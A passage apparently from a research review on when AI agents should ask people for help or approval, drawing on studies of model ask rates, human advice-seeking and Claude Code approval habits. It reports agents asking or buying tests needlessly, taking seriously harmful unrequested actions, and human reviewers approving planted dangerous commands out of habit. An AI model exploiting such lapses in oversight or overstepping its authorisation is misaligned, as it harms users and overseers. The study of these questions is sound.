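| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 86% | 86% | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 86% | 77% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 23% | 29% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

No model switched from asking to acting as the price rose. Each row covers only 35 failures, so a difference in cost of one or two retries may be chance, but the failure to stop asking at a price of 10 is too large to be chance. Llama did relatively well at the high price only because it rarely asked at any price. When a question cost 1, asking so rarely added as many as 5 retries per failure.

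The wording of the prompt mattered more than the price. At a price of 3, Cosmos-Reason2 asked about 46% of dropped objects when the prompt didn't mention costs and 86% when it did. When instructed to ask whenever its confidence was below the calculated threshold, it asked about only 11%. It rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 for every dropped object, so following the instruction meant not asking about the objects it most needed help with.

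InternVL3's choices varied with the kind of failure, again in the wrong direction. It asked for help in 86% of cases in which the robot dropped an object but in only 6% of cases in which the robot couldn't find the object, although the model's own diagnoses were less accurate when the object couldn't be found.

The models' "cannot be determined" answers were no better guide. In a separate test, the models chose a cause from a list that included this option. Qwen2.5-VL chose it for every dropped object when it came last, but at most 6% of the time when it came first. In that case, the model usually picked the second option. If an agent asked a human only after choosing "cannot be determined", how often it asked would depend on the order of the options.

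### What an answer is worth to the model

The questions were valuable. For the four models where Pathak and Krishna report accuracy after a reply, it was 70% to 81%, close to the human's 80%. The models did little more than match the reply to one of the listed causes.

This matching depended on the human using nearly the same words as the list. The researchers repeated the last step with replies that described what a bystander might have seen. For example, they replaced "That one is heavier than it looks" with a remark that the arm was straining. Cosmos3-Nano's accuracy after asking fell from 77% to 48%, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 79% to 54%. The other two models' accuracy fell much less.

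Residual error therefore depends partly on the agent. Without help, Cosmos3-Nano was correct about 35% of the time. A plainly worded reply raised its accuracy by about 42 percentage points, which saves 4.2 retries if a wrong repair counts as 10 retries. An indirect reply saved only about 1.3. A question that counts as 3 retries is therefore worth asking if the reply is plain but not if it is indirect, even though the human knows the same thing in both cases. The replies came from a fixed bank, whereas a real person could have clarified what they meant, but that would take another exchange, which would also count against asking.

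Force sensors gave some robots a cheaper source of information than the human. Adding a ten-line text summary of the force readings to the images raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on dropped objects from 31% to 51%. Reading the sensors costs half a retry, which brings the total cost of using them to about 6.4 retries, compared with 7.9 for acting on the images alone. Asking the human costs about 5.5 retries in total when the price of a question is 3 retries and 8.5 when it is 6, so the robot should ask at the lower price and read its sensors at the higher one. Cosmos-Reason2 gained nothing from the same summary, so for that model the sensors are not a substitute for a person.

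Small models can also give an answer the wrong weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told two models with about 2 billion parameters which of four options a predictor favoured and how often the predictor was right. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the odds a model gives that option should be 361 times higher when the predictor is right 95% of the time than when it is right 5% of the time. They were about 4.3 times higher for Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 times higher for Gemma 4 E2B.

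Both models also moved towards the predictor's choice when its stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than chance, and even when it was zero. An agent that behaved this way would follow unreliable users too readily. The asking rule assumes that the agent knows which answers to follow, so asking an unreliable human is worth even less to such an agent than the rule implies.

Agents can recognise useless answers and still keep requesting more. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned passages about unrelated subjects. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgments, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284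 questions and answered one unprompted. When the researchers made it answer, it was right on 114.

Zhang and colleagues then set a price of 0.05 per search, compared with 1 for a right answer. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still searched until their last permitted action, as they had when given only the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 did respond to the price, but it then answered almost every question whether or not the results had been useful, so it didn't weigh the price against the quality of the results. An agent that questioned a person the way the other three models searched would keep asking someone who plainly couldn't help, and people, unlike search engines, get tired of requests.

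### Stronger models

You et al. also ran a shorter version of their quiz on 46 models from nine developers, including commercial ones. The expert was 80% accurate and there was no fixed fee. At the highest waiting cost, where asking is always the worse choice, 28 models clearly asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 clearly asked on more than half. The other 18 did not necessarily avoid wasteful asking, because some models answered only 100 questions at each price, too few to rule out a low rate of it. The response format also varied between models.

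GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol were in this group, and were the only models tested with both an 80% accurate expert and a 95% accurate one. The researchers plotted the two models' ask rates at each price but didn't discuss them individually. They used 100 questions for the less accurate expert and a different set of 1,000 for the more accurate one, so any difference in ask rates between the two experts could come from the questions. The test therefore can't show whether these models give proper weight to the quality of an answer.

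*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) provides clearer evidence that a strong model can make this kind of choice well. It tested seven models on 324 simulated collaborations with a partner whose work might fail. The prompt stated the fees, the losses and how the partner's reliability could change, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each of three steps.

In one scenario, the model can delegate a job to a partner for free or pay 3.5 for a backup that guarantees success. Failure costs 12. If the partner succeeded at a similar job earlier, its chance of success is 73.5%, so delegating costs 0.265 × 12 = 3.18 on average and the model should delegate. If the partner failed earlier, its chance is 51%, so delegating costs 5.88 on average and the model should buy the backup.

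GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in 962 of 972 decisions. Other models usually responded to evidence about the partner in the right direction but bought too much protection. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in how the partner's work came about. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but it made the best available choice for both histories in only 31. For example, after a partner's success it bought a contract that was worthwhile only after a failure, and after a failure it bought an even more expensive one.

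The closest parallel to asking a question was a set of 74 scenarios in which the model could pay to test a partner before work began. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all 74. In the 32 where testing wasn't worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In 17 of those 32, neither available test could have reduced later costs, yet Sonnet 5 bought one in 15. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the opposite mistake, skipping 8 of the 42 worthwhile tests.

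Buying an unnecessary test can add little to the total cost. In one case, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046. Six of the seven models bought it, which raised their expected total cost by about 2.5%, from 10.01 to 10.26.

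## Do people ask, and agree to be asked, as the theory predicts?

People ask more when they are in doubt, as the asking rule predicts. They also tend to ask more, as predicted, when a mistake would do more harm and when help is cheaper or better, but these effects are often weak. People facing the same choice ask at very different rates. Users of AI agents make a related choice when they decide how often an agent needs their approval.

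### Guess, list everything or ask

In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues had 125 people choose replies in situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bar had either four or eight drinks, split evenly between two kinds, such as cocktails and soft drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want a particular one. The bartender could list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

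With eight drinks, people asked more often when the customer's taste was unclear. With four, they listed everything instead, so uncertainty about taste made no clear difference to how often they asked. The study varied the effort of giving a full answer, not the harm done by a mistake.

The researchers explain these choices through expected regret, which is how much worse people expect to do by taking their best action now than by acting with full information. It equals the value of an infallible answer, which was $5 for the doubtful hotel booking. In the bar, a short list is worth 1 if it covers the right kind of drink and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected regret of guessing is the chance of guessing wrong. Listing everything always satisfies the customer but wastes some effort, and that effort is its regret. Since the bartender would take the better of these two options, the expected regret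 is the smaller of the two figures. The probability of asking is then

1/(1 + exp(−τ(regret − c))).

Here c is the regret at which people ask half the time, and τ is how sharply they respond to regret. The best fit to the data had c at about 0.18 and τ at about 3.6. Putting the average fitted values into the formula gives:

| Drinks | Customer's taste | Chance of guessing wrong | Cost of listing everything | Expected regret | Implied ask rate |
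|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Unclear | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four | Unclear | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

With four drinks, the bartender never has to lose more than 0.11, so doubt about the customer's taste stops mattering. The model fitted the data significantly worse without either the doubt or the penalty for a full list.

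People ask more often as the regret rises, as the asking rule predicts, but without a sharp threshold. Under the strict rule, they would always ask when the regret is above 0.18 and never when it is below, but the implied ask rate rises only from 44% to 62% as the regret almost triples. Individuals may be inconsistent, or they may each have a sharp threshold but at different levels. The researchers also didn't vary how much trouble it was to ask, so the experiment can't show whether people ask less when asking is more trouble.

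### When a mistake does more harm

A second experiment, with 118 people, varied how much harm a mistake would do. In one low-harm scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and the mistake is opening the wrong one. In a high-harm scenario, the mistake is breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to act, to ask and to do something else.

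Going from no uncertainty to some raised the rating of asking by about 20 points, but further uncertainty didn't raise it more. The rule can explain this, because someone who picks at random is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three. If both error rates are above the person's threshold, adding the third cabinet gives them no more reason to ask.

People rated asking only about 4.5 points higher when mistakes were more harmful, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 8.5. Taken literally, the rule implies a much larger effect. Opening a cabinet takes about as long as asking which one to open, so c/L is close to 1 and there is little point in asking, while for the door c/L is close to zero. Yet some uncertainty raised the rating of asking by 19 points when mistakes were less harmful and by 21 when they were more harmful. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people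 trade off uncertainty against the harm a mistake would do, but in this experiment the effect of uncertainty hardly depended on that harm.

The small effect doesn't refute the rule, because nobody in these imagined scenarios had to wait for an answer or annoy a busy friend. If asking seemed to have almost no drawback, the threshold for asking was low in both conditions, and people had good reason to ask about the cabinet too. A stronger test would give asking a drawback, such as a delay.

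### Paying for advice

Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021), in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, did deduct points for help. Their 24 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, gaining 5 points if they were right and losing 5 if they were wrong. Before giving a final answer, they could give up 1 point to get the opinion of an adviser who was about ten percentage points more accurate than they were. A wrong answer therefore scored L = 10 points less than a right one, and following the advice gained 0.10 × 10 = 1 point on average, which equaled the deduction. Always asking and never asking had the same expected score, so participants could do better by asking only when in doubt.

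People bought advice roughly as the theory predicts. They bought it about 80% of the time when they were least confident and never when they were most confident. At the same level of confidence, the difficulty of the task made no difference to how often they bought it. This makes sense because the adviser had the same ten-point advantage on easy and hard tasks.

But individual ask rates ranged from 1% to 79%, averaging 25%, although the price and the adviser's advantage were the same for everyone. Average confidence didn't explain why the rates varied. People who bought less advice were also less likely to change their minds when free advice contradicted them, and someone who is going to ignore advice has no reason to buy it. On average, people switched in only 32% of these disagreements, although the adviser was right in more than 60% of them if the adviser's errors were independent of theirs.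 Because people switch so rarely, advice is worth less to them than the asking rule implies.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, varied how accurate the information was. A computer picked one of two decks of cards, and 500 people could buy up to three draws to help them work out which one. When each card pointed to the right deck only 52.5% or 55% of the time, the cards weren't worth their price, but most people bought at least one. When each card was 73% accurate, the best choice was to buy three, but 81% of people bought fewer.

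People bought more when the cards were more accurate, but the increase was too small. This seems to be mainly because they misjudged how much they could learn from a card. In another part of the experiment, they treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and strong evidence as weaker than it was. Curiosity may also have led some to buy worthless cards. Ambühl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, likewise found that people undervalue high-quality information, and attribute this to how people update their beliefs, not to their attitude to risk. Someone with these habits would consult poor advisers too often and good ones too rarely.

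The evidence on price is thinner:

- In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), use of an algorithm's investment advice fell by 21% on the day it stopped being free, even though people could name their own price.
- Participants in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) acquired too much information when it was expensive, so they didn't cut back enough.
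- Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, made 69 people type a code to see an AI's forecast. People tried in 54% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 42% when it had ten. The codes grew longer in the same order for everyone, so fatigue or a change in the tasks could also explain the fall.

In some rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri made people type a ten-character code to get the AI's forecast. When the time allowed was cut from ten seconds to eight, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 69% to 47%. People tried just as often, although each attempt was now worth less. Individuals differed widely here too. In the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 people never obtained the forecast, while three obtained it every time.

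### Handing decisions to an AI

People can also hand the whole decision to an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), they did so more often when they believed the AI was more accurate, as the rule predicts. But knowing that an AI is good isn't enough to decide which cases to give it.

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared people and an AI as delegators in a task of identifying what was in 100 photographs. Working alone, the AI was right 77.0% of the time and people 71.7%. When the AI passed a photograph to a human whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average human accuracy, overall accuracy rose to 87.0%. This is the asking rule with free questions. Perfect allocation would have achieved 89.9%.

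When people could pass photographs to the AI, they reached only 74.0% accuracy. They knew how accurate the AI was and delegation was free, so they should have delegated whenever they were more than 23% likely to be wrong. They would have scored 77% by handing over every photograph.

In a second study, people delegated 13% of the photographs. Advice to delegate unless they were certain raised this to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People followed the advice, but they were poor at judging which photographs they would get wrong. Among the harder photographs, neither their stated certainty nor how often they delegated varied with difficulty. In a further study, showing people the right answer and the AI's answer after each photograph did not change how much they delegated.

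In *Enhancing AI Use*, people delegated more often and more effectively when they both saw the AI's confidence before deciding and learned afterwards whether it had been right. Having only one of these either had no effect on their joint performance with the AI or made it worse.

### How often users let an agent ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs the user's approval for each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

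The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to seek approval. These figures come from Claude's classification of the sessions and don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

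Two explanations for the rise in automatic approval fit the theory. Suppose approving an action manually costs the user 30 cents of attention and catches 80% of wrong actions, and a mistake that gets through costs $30. If the user never rejects a correct action, manual approval is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.30/(0.8 × 30) = 1.25%. A new user who expects 2% of actions to be wrong should approve each one manually, then switch to automatic approval after learning that only 1% are wrong.

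The other explanation is that experienced users get better at spotting trouble while the agent works. If a user notices 70% of mistakes in time to undo them for $2, the average mistake costs 0.7 × $2 + 0.3 × $30 = $10.40, and the threshold rises to 3.6%. If we ignore the time spent watching, this user should stop approving each action even if 2% of them are wrong. Anthropic favours this explanation, and the rise in interruptions fits it better than trust alone, because users who found fewer mistakes would have less to interrupt. But anyone who stops approving each action, for whatever reason, has to interrupt to prevent a mistake, so more interruptions don't by themselves show how carefully experienced users watch.

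### Explanations that don't need the theory

Some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the default setting. Others may have grown tired of clicking to approve actions, without having any view on how often the agent makes mistakes. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

Self-selection could produce the whole rise in automatic approval even if no user changed their habits. Suppose one newcomer in five always uses automatic approval and the rest never do. If the first group are 2.7 times as likely as the rest to reach 750 sessions, they make up 40% of the users who get there. Users who reach 750 sessions are unusual in any case, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and reaching that total by the study's publication in February 2026 took about five sessions a day.

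A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), partly addresses self-selection. Claude rated each user's understanding of the task on a five-point scale. Each prompt led to about 12 actions in expert sessions and 5 in novice sessions, a difference of 140%. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt, or about 41% more from novice to expert. These factors therefore seem to explain much of the gap, but not all of it. However, the study measured users' expertise in the task, not their experience with the agent.

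It also found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Under the theory, this division is best if users know their own goals best and the agent is at least as good as they are at carrying them out. It is also the most convenient one.

Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The theory predicts such a fall, but the staff also gained experience over those months. Among users generally, the very longest turns nearly doubled in length between October and January. Their length grew smoothly across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause.

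We know less about whether users demand more control when the stakes are high. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Few types of action were both risky and highly autonomous, as we would expect if users kept closer control over risky actions. But few actions were risky at all, so that combination would be rare even if users ignored the stakes.

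## Do people who are asked for approval keep checking?

In the largest direct test so far, most people approved even an obviously dangerous command when a coding agent kept asking for permission, and the share who did so rose with the number of requests. In ordinary work, people also approve more as they gain experience with agents, but there it is much harder to tell whether they are being careless or have good reason to trust the agent.

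### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. At one point in each session, the study replaced the text of a routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

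Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as we would expect if frequent questions make people less attentive. But Anthropic doesn't report how many testers had seen that many prompts, or whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who click through quickly may also see more prompts, so part of the fall may come from comparing different people.

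An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People rejected 15% of the commands that it blocked but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. If both had reviewed every command, people would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because the projects weren't theirs and they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Anthropic was also defending a product change. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans would let the classifier decide by default instead of asking the user, and a low human catch rate supported the change.

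The catch rate was probably also lower because dangerous commands were rare. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests broke the user's instructions, and people caught 45% of those even with the plainest prompt. Ordinary use is closer to one bad command among dozens of harmless ones.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped checking. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Users can compare a plan with what they want, while judging a shell command takes technical knowledge. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, so the gap between 3% and 39% isn't purely due to how carefully users check.

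Many users have chosen to see fewer approval prompts. About 62% have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips checks.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users who choose manual approval may do different work, so the difference may not come from the quality of the checking.

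### What a low catch rate does to the threshold

If the reviewer never rejects a right action, the approval rule reduces to asking when the chance of error is above c/(dL), where d is the catch rate. Let a question cost 1 and a mistake cost 1,000. The last column adds the option of dropping the action, assuming that this costs 20 if the action was right:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Ask rather than act above | Drop rather than ask above |
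|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.0011 | 0.16 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 0.0074 | 0.021 |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | 0.02 | asking is never best |

If a command has a 1% chance of error, its expected loss is 10, and asking a human about it adds a loss of 1. The careful reviewer reduces the expected loss by 9 and the average tester reduces it by 1.36. The tester who has already seen 50 prompts reduces it by only 0.50, half the loss added by asking.

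An agent has less reason to ask someone who catches few errors, but that doesn't always mean it should go ahead without asking. With the tester who catches 5% of errors, the agent should act if the chance of error is below about 2%. Otherwise, it should drop the action or find a safer way to do the job.

Even 5% may overstate how much such a reviewer contributes. Claude Code's users reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected routine prompts at a similar rate, those who had seen 50 of them were barely more likely to reject the dangerous command than a routine one.

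### Habit or justified trust?

*Habituation at the Gate* looked for the same decline in real work. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

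The study didn't measure the quality of the code, so the approval rates are consistent with two very different explanations. Suppose reviewers approve every sound change and at first catch 90% of flawed ones. An approval rate of 27.9% would then mean 80% of the changes are flawed.

| | Flawed changes | Catch rate | Approval rate | Flawed and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 90% | 27.9% | 8.0% |
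| Later, if the code improved | 64% | 90% | 42.4% | 6.4% |
| Later, if checking got worse | 80% | 72% | 42.4% | 22.5% |

In one story reviewers let through slightly fewer flawed changes than before, and in the other almost three times as many.

The researchers favour habit as the explanation, mainly because reviewers commented less, but this evidence isn't convincing. They argue that someone whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, a reviewer should spend less effort on work that contains fewer errors, and better code should attract fewer comments because comments often point out problems. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but people usually have less to object to in a change they approve.

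In the study, a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did, so a general improvement in the agents is unlikely to be the main cause. The reviewers also didn't become more lenient towards everyone, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, so the changes probably weren't getting easier to review.

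That leaves habit and learned trust as possible explanations. Experienced reviewers may have learned what the agents do well, or how to give them clearer instructions and more suitable tasks, which would improve the code they reviewed even if the agents stayed the same. Workload may also matter. The median time between proposing a change and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog.

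*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that a more telling sign of people approving out of habit is that they disagree with the agent less as its work becomes more complex. If people object less to the same work, the agent could simply have improved, but improvement less easily explains fewer objections to harder work. Planting known errors, as Anthropic did, tests more directly whether people are still checking.

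### Less effort where the AI is confident

In the experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which the researchers updated in August 2026 with newer AI models, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. The researchers could measure accuracy as well as effort because they knew which statements were true. Beside each statement, people saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated. People could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer.

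People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. Spending less time on those statements makes sense, and if anything people cut back too little, because a statement that a calibrated AI rates at 100% has no error to find.

In a second experiment, people made 9% to 11% less effort, depending on the measure, when they saw the AI's estimates. This did little harm to their independent judgment. The clearest loss was on statements that the AI confidently rated false, where the accuracy of that judgment fell by about 2.7 percentage points. Their final answers were still more accurate with the estimates (72.3% right) than without them (68.9%).

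People weighed their own findings rather than simply copying the AI. When the AI was confident, they gave those findings too much weight and would have been right more often if they had followed it. They were most useful when the AI was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when its estimate was 50%.

The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide when its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and to give people the statements in between. Under the asking rule with free questions, this is an asking threshold of 0.31 to 0.33. The policy got 74.9% of statements right, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. Hiding the AI's estimate from the people judging the statements made almost no difference.

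An agent that requests approval for every routine command asks mostly about actions it is fairly sure of. People in this experiment made the least effort and contributed the least in such cases.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would send people 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, so the more competent AI should ask less, as the theory predicts. Asking would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, or about 3 points on the statements sent to people. On average, a question would be worth asking only if the burden of asking it were less than 3% of the harm from a wrong answer. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's.

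### Do people check more when more is at stake?

People who are asked for approval say they keep checking, especially when the stakes are high. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approve requests by default. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also said they check high-value work more closely than low-stakes work.

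*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, these 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did.

Both findings can be true. A developer on a medical system may check a deletion more carefully than a web search and still check both less carefully than a developer who builds games. In the same survey, 21% of developers often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside tools, which is some evidence that developers check riskier actions more carefully. Teams on dangerous systems may also rely on later tests to catch mistakes. If they don't, they review approval prompts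 least carefully where mistakes do the most harm.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These figures are self-reported, and people may not notice how little they check.

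### Checking the wrong thing

A person can also check carefully and still miss the error. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The programmers fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

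In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond running the supplied tests, but a check produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. In five of the 35 cases, people had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

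A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Halfway through, the researchers showed each participant the results of their first three tasks. The share of hidden defects that people fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that checking need not get steadily worse when people find out what they have missed. The study didn't vary the stakes, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

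### Do better displays help?

Part of the problem is that some prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

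Giving people more information doesn't necessarily help them catch an agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong. One display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The second added a checklist of the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions, and links to the evidence. Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the first display to 77.1% with the second, but the detailed results imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The whole gain came from the right answers, because people rejected two of them with the first display and none with the second.

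People caught errors at the same rate as before, but their confidence when they missed one rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The checklist may have contributed, because it marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met. In an earlier round of the research, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

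The displays that Hossain and colleagues tested raised the catch rate, mostly by giving people the missing facts. A plain log of events, shown with the user's original instruction, raised it from 45% to 67.5%. Stating the combined effect of those events raised it to 76%, though that further increase could be due to chance. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the fullest screen.

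Both sets of facts came from a record that the agent couldn't alter, which may be why they helped more than a checklist based on the agent's own account. But each person made only 12 decisions, so the experiment can't show whether a better screen would still help after 50.

Sending fewer requests doesn't guarantee more careful answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking about every action. People had set most of their rules to "ask", and they had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case sending fewer would do little to keep people attentive. People may also have assumed that their rules had already filtered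 out the worst requests.

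## Can training or an outside rule correct an agent's ask rate?

Training can teach a model to weigh the downsides of asking against those of acting, or an outside rule can determine when the model asks. In experiments, both have greatly improved models' decisions. But both require figures such as the burden of a question or the reliability of the human, which are often hard to obtain.

### Teaching a model the calculation

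DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which had made poor use of information about how bad errors and escalations were, on worked answers that all followed the same steps. Each answer calculated the error rate from the accuracy stated with the case, then multiplied it by how many times worse an error was than an escalation. If the result was above 1, the model should escalate. For example, if the accuracy is 91% and an error is 20 times as bad as an escalation, the result is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the model should escalate.

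The model was trained on hotel bookings, loan applications and online comments, with cost ratios from 2 to 50. It made only one error in testing, in a case where acting and escalating had the same cost. It made no errors on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

Without the accuracy note, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually 75% to 85%.

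Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because it had learned the calculation but not how to judge its own accuracy. If it assumes an accuracy of 80% in every case, the calculation favors acting when an error costs 2 or 4 times as much as an escalation, and escalating at 8 times or more. These choices are often right at extreme ratios, because few cases are certain enough to justify acting when an error costs 50 times as much. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends more on the case, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

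### Lower regret but less consistency

You et al. trained three small models with prompts that stated the expert's accuracy and the fees but not the model's own accuracy, so each model had to judge its own chance of being right. The researchers tried three training methods. One rewarded a higher expected score, one had the model copy the better choice, and one trained it to consult with a probability that rose gradually with the benefit of consulting.

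Each method reduced regret in every model, by 59% to 87% on new questions. Regret started at 0.100 to 0.129 points per question and fell to 0.016 to 0.041. The accuracy of the models' own answers changed by at most one percentage point.

But the models also became less consistent. The researchers gave each model the same question under three sets of terms that gave consulting the same expected score. The share of questions on which a model's three choices differed rose from 5–10% to 11–31%.

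Both results can be true because a model that ignores the terms is perfectly consistent. Suppose two models are each 70% sure of an answer, so answering is worth 0.70 points, and consulting is worth 0.60 on all three sets of terms:

| Expert's accuracy | Fee | Model that ignores the terms | Model that roughly follows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.35 | Consults | Consults |
| 80% | 0.20 | Consults | Answers |
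| 65% | 0.05 | Consults | Answers |

The first model is consistent but loses 0.10 points every time. The second gives the expert's accuracy slightly too much weight, so its choices differ, but it loses only 0.033 points on average.

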